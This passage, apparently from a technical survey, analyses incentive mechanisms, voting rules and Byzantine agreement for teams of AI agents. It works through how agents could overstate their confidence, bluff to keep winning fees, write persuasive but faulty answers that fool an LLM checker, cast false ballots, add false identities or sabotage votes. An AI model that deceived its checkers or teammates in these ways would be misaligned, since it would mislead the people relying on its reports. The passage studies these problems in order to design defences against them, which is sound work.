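An agent may also be wrong about its own ability, or judge its work by a different standard from the buyer's. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, give the example of a company that considers its rendered images good enough for a feature film when the studio that ordered them does not. Their mechanism asks every agent to estimate every agent's chance of success, then combines the estimates, for example as a weighted average, into a measure they call trust.

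These reports give agents a new way to cheat. Suppose a task is worth 100, two agents can do it at no cost, and their honest estimates are as follows.

| Source of the estimate | Agent 1's chance | Agent 2's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should win. Suppose the team pays on results as before, but ignores the winner's own reports when it calculates the rival's surplus. If agent 1 reports that agent 2 always fails, agent 2's average falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. The only remaining estimate of agent 2 is its own, 0.6, so the rival's surplus counts as 60. Agent 1 therefore expects a profit of 70 − 60 = 10, when it would have earned nothing by reporting honestly.

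Ramchurn and colleagues remove this incentive by making the losers' pay depend on the result too. The winner receives the value of the task if it succeeds, minus an amount that its own reports can't affect. Each loser receives the same value, minus the winner's claimed cost and a similar amount. Every agent's expected profit rises and falls with the team's expected surplus, so every agent wants the best candidate to win. If the amount is 60 for both agents, each receives 40 when the work succeeds and pays 60 when it fails. Agent 1 expects 20 if it lets agent 2 do the work, but only 10 if it discredits agent 2 and does the work itself.

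The proof assumes that each agent believes the others' estimates when it works out its prospects. Otherwise, honesty is best only if the others are honest. Agents must also accept fines for other agents' failures. To attract agents with a 0.3 chance of success, the team would have to reduce the fixed amount to 30. Two agents would then cost it 100 on average for work that succeeds 80% of the time and so is worth 80. Ramchurn and colleagues can lower this cost by calculating each agent's amount from the other agents' reports.

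Paying losers also gives agents a reason to use false names, since an agent can collect a payment for each extra name without doing any work. Computing time is also a limit, because it grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Ramchurn and colleagues' program took less than a minute for 50 agents and 6 tasks, but hours for 70 agents and 8 tasks.

### When the checker makes mistakes

In a team of language models, another model often judges whether work has succeeded, and it can be wrong. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts payment on results to this situation. In a reverse auction, the sellers bid. Here the sellers are language model providers competing to answer a query. The buyer commits to a checker before the bidding. The payment rule is the one from Porter and colleagues, with the checker's verdict in place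 of the true result.

A seller's best bid is then the value of the task times its own estimate of the chance that the checker will accept its answer, minus its cost. The chance of acceptance can differ from the chance that the answer is right. In the example with A and B, suppose the checker accepts B's work 80% of the time, although only 60% of it is good, and accepts A's work 90% of the time. B bids 80 − 10 = 70 and beats A's bid of 60. B receives 80 − 60 = 20 on average and makes a profit of 10, while the team keeps 40 instead of 50. The wrong agent wins even though B bid exactly as intended. An agent that learns to write persuasive but faulty answers can therefore exploit the checker without misreporting.

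An overconfident agent, by contrast, can lose money on the jobs it wins. If the checker is perfect and B sincerely but wrongly believes that it succeeds 80% of the time, B again bids 70 and wins, but it loses an average of 10 per job. B bears this loss for its error, but the auction has still chosen the wrong agent.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much surplus such errors can cost:

expected loss ≤ 2 × V × L × (M₁ + M₂)

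V is the value of the task. M₁ measures the typical size of the checker's errors, and M₂ measures the same for the worst-informed seller. Both are on the scale of an ability score, which a curve converts into a chance of success, and L is the slope of that curve at its steepest. Together, the errors can shift any seller's estimated surplus by at most V × L × (M₁ + M₂). The auction may overrate the winner and underrate the best seller at the same time, so the loss in surplus can be up to twice that amount. For the common logistic curve, L is 1/4, so if M₁ and M₂ are both 0.2, the auction could lose up to 20 on a task worth 100.

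The incentive proof assumes that a seller can learn nothing about its own chances of success from rivals' bids. This assumption can fail, because low bids from everyone else may mean that the query is harder than it looks. If rivals' bids would shift a seller's estimate of its chances by at most 5 percentage points, it can gain at most 5 by misreporting on a task worth 100. The buyer can also lose money if the checker is too lenient. Chen and colleagues suggest that sellers pay into a reserve in advance to cover any fines.

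The auction was tested on records of 11 language models answering questions from six benchmarks. On all six, it offered a better trade-off between cost and quality than five existing methods, though its lead over the next best ranged from 0.03 down to 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small prediction networks generated the bids, without any attempt to manipulate the auction. The test therefore supports the auction as a way to choose models, but only the proof supports the claim that it resists manipulation.

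### Advertised skills and the market for lemons

Many agents find work without an auction, by advertising their skills on agent cards, which have no field for how often an agent succeeds. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies to this kind of advertising the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about markets where buyers can't judge quality before they buy.

1. Listing a skill costs nothing. If one kind of advertisement attracted more trust than another, every agent would use it.
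2. Callers therefore can't tell good agents from bad ones, and trust everyone who lists the skill to the same, average degree.
3. An agent that spends money on becoming reliable gets no more work, and no better pay, than one that doesn't. It stops spending, or leaves if it can earn more elsewhere.
4. The average falls, and in the end only unreliable agents remain.

The damage grows when agents delegate to one another. If each of three agents in a chain is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right only 0.85³, or about 61%, of the time. Agents built on similar models may well fail on the same inputs, which would raise this figure, up to 85% if they always fail together. If their errors never coincide, it drops to 55%. With independent errors, a check after each step that catches and repairs half the errors would raise the 61% to 79%.

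Mittal proposes credentials that unreliable agents would find expensive to fake. In the simplest case, reliable agents get the credential for free, and it separates good agents from bad ones exactly when

c > g

where c is the cost of faking it and g is the gain from passing as reliable. A caller can raise c with test tasks whose answers it already knows, or by relying on an outside examiner that publishes results others can reproduce.

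Reputation also raises c, because an agent caught overclaiming loses future work. Mittal estimates this loss at roughly g × p × d/(1 − d), where p is the chance of detection in each period and d is how much the agent values the next period relative to the current one. For an agent with d = 0.9, reputation alone deters overclaiming if callers detect it more than about 11% of the time. An agent that can return under a new name loses much less, and attackers can corrupt the reputation records.

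In Mittal's simulation, when callers believed advertisements, the share of agents that invested in reliability fell from half to nearly zero within a few rounds. The share settled at 58% when faking a credential cost 1.5 times the gain. The simulation contained no language models and made the same assumptions as the proofs, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it.

The argument is strongest for work that callers can't check even afterwards. If they can check it, they can pay on results and largely ignore the advertisements. But test tasks and reputation also depend on checkable work, so Mittal's remedies are weakest for work that can't be checked, and Mittal accepts that the problem may be unsolvable there. Unlike payment on results, credentials based on outside tests can expose an agent that sincerely overrates itself before it does any damage.

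### The Confidence Game

A failure doesn't prove that an agent lied, since honest agents fail too. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models how this affects the threat of losing a reputation. The amounts below are the paper's multiplied by 100.

A user has two tasks to complete in sequence. Each is worth 100 to her, minus 50 for her effort if she does it herself. She can instead pay an agent 10 to try it, which is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Only the agent learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%), and it then reports one of these two figures. Honest agents report the true one, and strategic agents report whichever brings in more fees. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and less able agents only 20%. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how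 able it is, and she sees how well it does only if she hires it.

Agents can't all stay honest in this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a report of 85%. A strategic agent could then report 85% on a hard task, take the fee and keep its reputation. In the second round it no longer needs to protect its reputation, so it reports 85% whenever that gets it hired.

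How much the agent bluffs in the first round depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to be more able or less able, and expects strategic agents to report 85% every time.

- If she is 90% sure that the agent is honest, one failure does little harm. She would still expect it to succeed 62% of the time after its next report of 85%, which is enough to hire it again. A strategic agent therefore bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future.
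- If she is only 50% sure, a failure lowers that figure to 45% and she stops hiring the agent. By bluffing on a hard task, the agent gains a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. It still bluffs on every hard task if the next fee matters so little to it that 85% of that fee is worth less than the current one.

A reputation for honesty can protect an agent that bluffs. The risk of losing that reputation reduces bluffing only when the reputation is fragile and the agent is patient, and even then some bluffing remains. In Arghal and colleagues' equations, a patient agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks when both of the user's beliefs are at 50%.

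The rate is so high because an honest report of 15% also counts against the agent by suggesting that it is less able. If strategic agents bluffed less often, the user wouldn't rehire an agent after a low report, so an agent with a hard task would gain nothing from honesty. If they bluffed more often, a low report would be strong enough evidence of honesty to get the agent its next job, and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile. The rate settles where the user is undecided about rehiring an agent that has just made a low report. It doesn't depend on exactly how patient the agent is. With some other beliefs, a low report doesn't put the next job at risk, and the rate settles where the user is undecided about rehiring an agent that has just failed.

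These results depend on the fee being the same for success and failure. Under the rule from Porter and colleagues, with the user's own work as the rival bid, the agent would receive 50 for a success and pay 50 for a failure. A bluff on a hard task would then lose 35 on average, even in the last round. Another option is a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives honest forecasts the highest average score, but Arghal and colleagues note that the guarantees of such rules can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision.

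An agent may also understate its confidence if a low report has become a better sign of success than a high one. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is honest, and strategic agents report 15% on every easy task and 85% on a quarter of hard ones. The user then expects a high report on 20% of easy tasks, all from honest agents, and on 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of hard tasks, all from strategic agents. A high report therefore gives the user no information about whether the task is easy or hard. If strategic agents report 85% on more than a quarter of hard tasks, a low report becomes the better sign. An agent with an easy task can then report 15% to get hired, while an agent with a hard task can report 85% so that the user turns it down and never sees it fail.

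Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent will understate its confidence only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest, whatever the fee or the value of the task. The user must also have learned to treat low reports as a better sign than high ones, because an agent has no reason to understate its confidence to a user who hires only after high reports.

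## Proofs about strategic voting

VCG and similar rules make honesty profitable by paying and charging agents. Teams usually vote without payments, so an agent that cares about the result will cast whichever ballot leads to the result it likes best, which isn't always the honest one.

Suppose three agents choose among four plans by the Borda rule. Each agent ranks the plans, giving 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last.

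| Ballots | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 together (both rank x, y, z, w) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 3, honest (y, x, z, w) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total if agent 3 is honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 3, false (y, z, w, x) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total if agent 3 lies | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

With honest ballots, x beats y 8 to 7. If agent 3 moves x from second place to last, y wins 7 to 6. Agents 1 and 2 can retaliate by moving y to last place. But if both do this while agent 3 keeps its false ballot, x and z tie with 6 points each. The tie-break could then pick z, although all three agents prefer both x and y to z.

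### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Other voting rules have the same weakness. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about every rule that meets three conditions:

- It always picks exactly one winner, and chance plays no part.
- At least three options can win. An option that loses whatever the ballots doesn't count.
- Agents may have any order of preference among the options.

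Every such rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship, in which one fixed agent always gets its favourite among the options that can win. A rule is manipulable if, for at least one set of ballots, some agent would get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences while the others' ballots stay the same. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens.

Gibbard (1973) derived the theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* from a more general result that also covers ballots other than rankings. That result therefore applies when voters score plans from 0 to 5, as SALE's jurors do. The theorem does not apply to VCG, which does not meet the third condition. VCG's designers assume that every agent prefers more money to less, so they already know part of what each agent wants.

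### Why the theorem holds

Ninjbat (2018) gives a short proof in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*. It starts with a strategy-proof rule under which an option wins whenever everyone ranks it first. A group is decisive if its members can make any option win by all ranking it first. The whole team is therefore decisive, and the proof shrinks the decisive group until one agent remains. With three agents and plans a, b and c, the proof runs as follows.

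1. If every agent ranks a or b first, one of those two wins. In the simplest case, a and b fill the top two places on every ballot. Suppose c won anyway. Let the agents that favour a swap a and b, one agent at a time. No swap can make a or b win, because the agent making it would have gained by lying. But after the last swap everyone ranks b first, so b must win, which is a contradiction.
2. If a wins when a group ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last, the group is decisive. An agent that ranks a last would welcome any other winner, so if it could stop a with a different ballot, it would have a reason to lie. A similar argument extends the group's power to the other plans.
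3. Let agent 1 rank a first and b last, while agents 2 and 3 rank b first and a last. By step 1, a or b wins. If a wins, agent 1 is decisive by itself. If b wins, agents 2 and 3 are decisive together.
4. In the latter case, let agents 1 and 2 rank a first and b last, while agent 3 does the opposite. If b wins, agent 3 is decisive by itself. If a wins, change agent 2's ballot to a, b, c and then agent 1's to c, a, b. Plan c can't win now, because agent 2 ranks it last and could get b by joining agent 3 in ranking b first. Plan b can't win either, because agent 1 ranks it last and could get a by going back to its old ballot. So a still wins without agent 1's support. Two more changes of this kind leave a winning when agent 2 ranks it first and both others rank it last, so agent 2 is decisive by itself.

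An agent that is decisive by itself is a dictator.

### Rules that avoid the theorem

With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a false vote can only help the option the agent likes less. But a person or agent must first narrow the choice to two options, and may have more influence than any voter.

A team can also use a strategy-proof rule when its options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent has an ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe the median rule for such preferences. Suppose five agents vote on how many minutes to spend on testing, and their ideals are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90. The median is 30. The agent that wants 50 gains nothing by asking for 100, because the median stays at 30, and asking for less than 30 would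 move the result further from its ideal. If the team used the average instead, which is 40, the same agent could ask for 100 and get the 50 it wants. However, rival plans for a piece of software rarely lie on a line. Conitzer and Walsh add that a team can't solve this by rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked, because that only forces agents to misreport.

Voting rules that use chance can also be strategy-proof. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples. A team can draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, or draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. With the honest ballots from the Borda example, a random ballot selects x two times in three and y one time in three. A random pair selects x half the time and y a third of the time. One time in six, the draw pairs z with w and z wins, although everyone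 prefers both x and y to z.

Gibbard proved that when voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof rule of this type is a lottery over rules that either let a single ballot decide or allow only two options to win. If the team must also never choose an option that everyone ranks below another, it has to pick a dictator at random. With equal chances, a saboteur in a team of ten would get its way a tenth of the time, however strongly the other nine disagreed.

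### Rules that are hard to manipulate

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed that a manipulable voting rule might still be safe in practice if working out a profitable false ballot takes too long.

Many common rules fail this test. Bartholdi and colleagues give a simple procedure for an agent that knows the other ballots. The agent puts its favourite first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating or tying the favourite. In the Borda example, agent 3 puts y first, which gives y a total of 7. It can't put x second, because x would have 8, but it can put z there. If it put x third, x would tie with y, so w goes third and x last, which gives the false ballot from the table. The procedure finds a winning ballot whenever one exists under Borda, plurality (which counts only first places) and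 Copeland's method (which compares options in pairs and counts victories minus defeats).

Bartholdi and colleagues then proved that manipulation is NP-complete under a variant of Copeland's method from chess tournaments, so no known method solves every case quickly when there are many options. The variant breaks ties in favor of the option whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Moving one option on the ballot can change several others' scores, so an agent can't fill in its ballot one place at a time.

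NP-completeness gives a small team little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases as the number of options grows. With four plans, a manipulator has only 24 possible rankings to try, and with five plans, 120. Even ten plans allow about 3.6 million, which a computer can check quickly. Typical cases are easier than the worst ones. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, is also NP-hard to manipulate, but Conitzer and Walsh report that one algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of options.

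Manipulable cases don't become extremely rare in large elections either. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, studied n voters who rank k options at random. They proved that the chance that some voter can gain by lying is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶)

where ε is the share of ballot combinations whose result one would have to change to make the rule strategy-proof. The figure is far too small to say anything about a team of three, and Mossel and Rácz didn't try to make it tight. What matters is its form, because it doesn't shrink exponentially as voters or options are added.

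Not knowing how the others will vote may be a greater obstacle to a manipulator. Sealed, simultaneous ballots would hide the other agents' votes from agent 3. They may help less when all agents run on the same model, since an agent could then predict its teammates' ballots by working out how it would vote in their place.

### A benchmark for false ballots

Small elections have so few possible ballots that researchers can check them all and find every dishonest one that would benefit a voter. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built this way, with 600 elections that each have five voters and three to five options. The elections use plurality, Borda, Copeland, instant-runoff or approval voting (where each voter approves any number of options). A model would play one voter and see the other four ballots. For each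 election, a program tries every ballot this voter could cast and records which ones give the voter a better result than an honest ballot. The researchers selected the elections so that exactly half have such a ballot, which means the benchmark can't show how common these opportunities are.

The paper contains no results from language models. It describes a planned run of 9,600 responses and reports what three simple policies would achieve. An honest voter never gains from a lie, and a perfect manipulator gains in all 300 elections where that is possible, moving the result up its own ranking by an average of 1.26 places. A voter that picks a valid ballot at random gains in 22% of these elections:

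| Rule | Random ballot improves the result | Average gain for a perfect manipulator, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 |
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Borda | 12.8% | 1.32 |

These percentages don't measure how hard a rule is to manipulate deliberately. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small neural networks with limited information learned to manipulate Borda fairly easily but had trouble with instant-runoff, which is the opposite of the order found with random ballots.

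The benchmark also measures how often a voter casts a false ballot when no lie can help. The random voter does so 92.8% of the time. However, the measure counts any ballot that differs from the honest ranking, even under plurality, where changes below first place have no effect. A careless model could therefore look dishonest.

### Votes on facts

Agents also vote on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a program contains a bug. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, distinguish these votes from votes on preferences because the purpose of voting on such questions is accuracy. Strategy-proofness does little to make the result accurate. Majority voting between two answers is strategy-proof, but only in the sense that an agent does best by voting for the answer it wants, which may not be the answer it believes.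 An agent that wants its own code approved will vote "no bug" even if it has found one.

If all agents do vote for what they believe, the classic argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of n agents (an odd number) is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

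P = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over every h greater than n/2

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h agents are right. If p is above one half, P rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.7, three agents are right 78% of the time and eleven are right 92% of the time. If p is below one half, adding agents makes the result worse. With p = 0.4, three agents are right 35% of the time and eleven only 25%.

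The theorem fails without independent errors. Secret ballots stop agents from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, votes are still correlated if they have common causes, such as the same misleading evidence. Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on ordinary questions but only 30% of the time on misleading ones, which make up a fifth of the total. A single agent is right 78% of the time, and five agents are right 82.6% of the time. A very large team is right only 80% of the time, because it gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general formula for this limit, and also an effective number of independent voters

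n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

where γ is the correlation between two agents' errors. However large n becomes, n_eff stays below 1/γ, which is about 3 in this example.

Current language models' errors can be far more correlated than that. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the voting records of 28 models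 also show errors on the same cases.

A unanimous vote can be weak evidence when voters' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about one in 66. A manipulator can cause this kind of failure without controlling any votes, by planting a false claim in a document that every voter reads.

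A hidden saboteur can make a unanimous vote a sign of error. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each independently right with probability 0.9. The majority is then right 81% of the time. But whenever all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the team could raise its accuracy to 82% by reversing unanimous verdicts. This works only if the team knows that it has a saboteur and that the saboteur always votes for the wrong answer.

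### Weighting votes by accuracy

When some agents are more accurate than others, equal votes waste information. Shapley and Grofman show that if errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each agent the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. The reason is that a vote from an agent with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. In a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and one of the best members alone is right 90% of the time. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In effect, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

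The formula is dangerous if agents report their own p. With natural logarithms, an honest agent with p = 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, and three of them have 4.16. An agent that claims 0.99 gets a weight of 4.60 and outvotes all three. If its true accuracy is 0.6, the team's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 60%. The weight also grows without bound as the claim approaches certainty. If the team capped claims at 0.95, that agent could no longer overrule the other three when they agreed, but it would still decide every split vote among them, and the team would be right 80% of the time.

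Small exaggerations can also lower a group's accuracy. For three agents with accuracies of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the best rule is to follow the third agent alone. If the weakest agent claims 0.65, the weighted vote becomes a simple majority vote, and the group's accuracy drops from 70% to 67.3%.

A team can instead estimate p from each agent's past results. Shapley and Grofman also suggest having voters rate each other when there is no track record, but this gives agents another chance to misreport.

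### Choosing the options and their order

An agent that controls the agenda can sometimes decide the result even if every agent votes honestly. Suppose three agents rank three plans as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two agents prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the team votes on two plans first and then votes between the winner and the remaining plan, the plan that enters last always wins. An agent that wants a therefore schedules b against c first. Plan b wins that round and then loses to a.

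The voters can respond by lying about their preferences. The agent that ranks a last can vote for c in the first round, even though it prefers b. Plan c then wins that round and goes on to beat a, so the agent gets its second choice instead of its last.

An agent can manipulate a vote by adding options as well as by ordering them. In the Borda example, suppose agent 3 proposes two slightly altered copies of y, and everyone ranks them just below the original. With six plans, each ballot now gives 5 points for first place, down to 0 for last. Agents 1 and 2 each give x 5 points and y 4, while agent 3 gives y 5 and x only 2 because it ranks the copies between them. Plan y wins 13 to 12, even though every agent votes honestly.

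Under plurality voting, a near-copy of a plan takes votes from the original. If four agents favour x and three favour y, a near-copy of x that attracts two of x's four supporters lets y win with three votes, against two each for x and its copy. A team that lets any member add options therefore needs some way to merge near-identical ones.

### Duplicate voters

In a simple majority vote, an agent outnumbered three to one can win by adding three false names. Strategy-proof rules don't prevent this, because their proofs assume one ballot per agent. Under the random-ballot rule, the same three names raise the agent's chance of getting its way from one in four to four in seven. In the vote on testing time, the agent that wants 50 minutes can add two names that ask for the same, which moves the median from 30 to 50. Conitzer and Walsh report that rules that resist false names face even stricter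 limits than strategy-proof rules, and that single-peaked preferences no longer offer an attractive way around those limits.

False names also defeat a cap on claimed accuracy. An agent that claims an accuracy of 0.8 under each of four names has a total weight of 5.55, more than the combined 4.16 of three honest agents at 0.8. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating voters whose errors are correlated as a bloc, with one weight based on the bloc's accuracy. This would remove the gain from extra names, but the team first has to find out which voters form a bloc. A manipulator can make this harder by having its false identities disagree on questions it doesn't care about.

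## Proofs about reaching agreement when some members lie

The voting rules above assume that everyone counts the same ballots. In a team without a central authority, each agent sees only the messages it receives, and a Byzantine agent can tell one teammate it votes for x and another it votes for y. Honest agents that apply the same rule may then announce different winners. The same can happen with bids.

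Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when honest members can prevent this. They were thinking of computers that have to agree on a clock time or a sensor reading although some of them are faulty. Two years later they retold the problem as a story, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. Whenever a member announces something, a solution has to meet two conditions:

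- All honest members record the same value for the announcement.
- If the announcer is honest, they record the value it announced.

### Why three members can't tolerate one liar

Suppose agents A, B and C bid for a task, and the lowest bid wins. A bids 50 and B bids 70. C tells A that it bids 40, and B tells A that C's bid was 60. Either B or C could be lying:

- If B is the liar, C bid 40 to both of them and B misquoted it.
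- If C is the liar, it bid 40 to A and 60 to B, and B is repeating what it heard.

A receives the same messages either way. It has to record 40 in case C is honest, so it also records 40 when C is the liar. B heard 60 from C, but A says that C bid 40. B can't rule out that C honestly bid 60 and A is lying, so it has to record 60. The two honest agents now hold different records, so A waits for C to do the work while B waits for A. Pease and colleagues prove that no number of further rounds of messages would help.

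Larger teams fail in the same way if a third of the members lie. If a protocol let six members tolerate two liars, three agents could use it by each playing the part of two members. One lying agent would control only two parts, so the three agents would have solved a problem that has no solution. To tolerate f liars, a team of n members therefore needs

n ≥ 3f + 1

Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower this number. Lamport and colleagues show that it also applies when the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

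### How four members manage it

The protocol for four members takes two rounds. In the first, every agent sends its bid to the others. In the second, every agent tells the others the bids it received. Each agent then has three reports of every teammate's bid, one direct and two relayed, and records the value that appears in at least two of them. If all three differ, it records "no bid".

Suppose A, B and C honestly bid 50, 70 and 65. D is a liar that bids 40 to A and C but 60 to B. The honest agents receive these reports of D's bid:

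| Agent | Directly from D | Relayed by the other honest agents | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 (from B), 40 (from C) | 40 |
| B | 60 | 40 (from A), 40 (from C) | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 (from A), 60 (from B) | 40 |

If D had given three different figures, each honest agent would have received all three and recorded "no bid". D can also lie in the second round, for example by telling B that A bid 90. But B has heard 50 from both A and C, so it records 50. All three honest agents have the same list, so under the second-price rule they all conclude that D has won and should receive 50.

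They don't need to find out who lied. A knows that either B or D did, because their accounts of D's bid differ, but it can't tell which.

Agents need f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f liars, and in these rounds they also report what others told them about what others said. One announcement takes 9 messages in a team of four, 156 in a team of seven that tolerates two liars, and 3,609 in a team of ten that tolerates three. Lamport and colleagues note that agents could combine messages to send fewer.

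### What signatures change

The three-agent team fails because B could be misquoting C. Digital signatures prevent misquoting because anyone can check them but nobody can forge them. If C sends A a signed bid of 40 and B a signed bid of 60, A and B can exchange the bids and see that C lied. Both then apply the same fallback, such as ignoring C's bid. If C signed only the bid of 40, B cannot support a claim that C bid 60, so A ignores it.

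If members sign their messages, the honest ones can agree on a common list no matter how many members lie. The liars may still outvote them unless the team has at least 2f + 1 members, where f is the number of liars. A later note on the 1980 paper gives this figure for signed messages.

These results also assume a known time limit within which every honest message arrives. Language models can take seconds over one task and hours over another, so an agent may not know whether a teammate is slow or silent. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) recall in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that without such a limit the bound is 3f + 1, even with signatures. A team of three that tolerates one liar can't wait for a third signature that may never come, so it has to act on two. A lying C could then sign one decision with A and a different one with B. A team of four acts on three signatures.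 Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest and won't sign conflicting decisions.

Signatures don't stop one party from joining under several names, each with its own key. Nine honest agents can tolerate at most four liars under the 3f + 1 bound, so a party with five false names could break the guarantee of agreement.

### Agreement, validity and liveness

Researchers usually ask three things of a consensus protocol:

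- Agreement means that no two honest members decide differently.
- Validity ties the decision to what honest members put in. A common version requires that if they all start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- Liveness means that every honest member eventually decides.

Any two of agreement, validity and liveness are easy to achieve without the third. A team that always picks plan 1 has agreement and liveness, but it violates validity when every honest member proposed plan 2. If each member follows its own proposal, the team has validity and liveness but not agreement. A team that never decides lacks liveness but can't violate agreement or validity. Definitions of validity also differ. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, an experiment with language models, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) count a result as valid only if an honest agent proposed it at the start.

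### Agreement on a false bid

The honest agents in the four-member example agree that D bid 40. D's real cost may be 90, or D may lack a tool the task requires. The protocol has still worked, because it guarantees only that the honest agents use the same bid.

Lamport and colleagues point out the same limit for hardware. If a broken sensor supplies a meaningless reading, the protocol makes all the computers use it. For important inputs they recommend several sensors, such as more than one radar. A team can follow this advice for facts that several agents can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, but not for D's cost, which only D knows. The team still needs suitable payments or outside tests to discourage false claims about costs and abilities. Consensus only ensures that everyone applies those payments or tests to the same claims.

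Liars can also swing a majority vote when all members agree on what the ballots were. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan can be called bad. That is reasonable for preferences, but in a vote on a fact, one side is wrong however close the vote is. Suppose seven honest reviewers correctly decide, by four votes to three, that a program has a bug. Three liars can turn this into a vote of six to four for releasing it.

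Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own protocol, which issues a signed certificate for a team's verdict on a claim. If five honest agents voted that the evidence was insufficient and three voted that it supported the claim, two liars could force a tie by voting "support". The published rule broke ties in favour of "support", so the protocol certified the liars' verdict without violating any of its proven guarantees. They fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

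### Trimmed averages

If agents report numbers, a team can limit the influence of liars by dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging. Suppose four honest agents estimate that a task will take 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours, and a liar says 40. The average of all five is 12.4. Without the 4 and the 40, it is 6, close to the honest agents' average of 5.5.

To allow for f liars, the team drops the f highest and f lowest values. This always removes any false value above or below all the honest ones, so the result stays within the range of the honest estimates. A liar can still move the result within that range. It gets a result of 6 whether it reports 40 or 7, and 5 if it reports 4. No filter can identify a report of 7 as false when an honest agent also reported 7. A liar can move the result further when the honest agents disagree more. The method also fails if there are more liars than the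 team allowed for. With two liars at 40 and only one value dropped from each end, the average is 14.5.

A liar may also say 40 to one agent and 0 to another, so that the first gets a result of 6 and the second gets 5. The agents can reduce this difference by announcing their new values, then trimming and averaging again. In a team of five with one liar, each round cuts the largest gap between honest agents to a third or less. In this example, the gap falls from 3 hours to 1 hour and then to 20 minutes.

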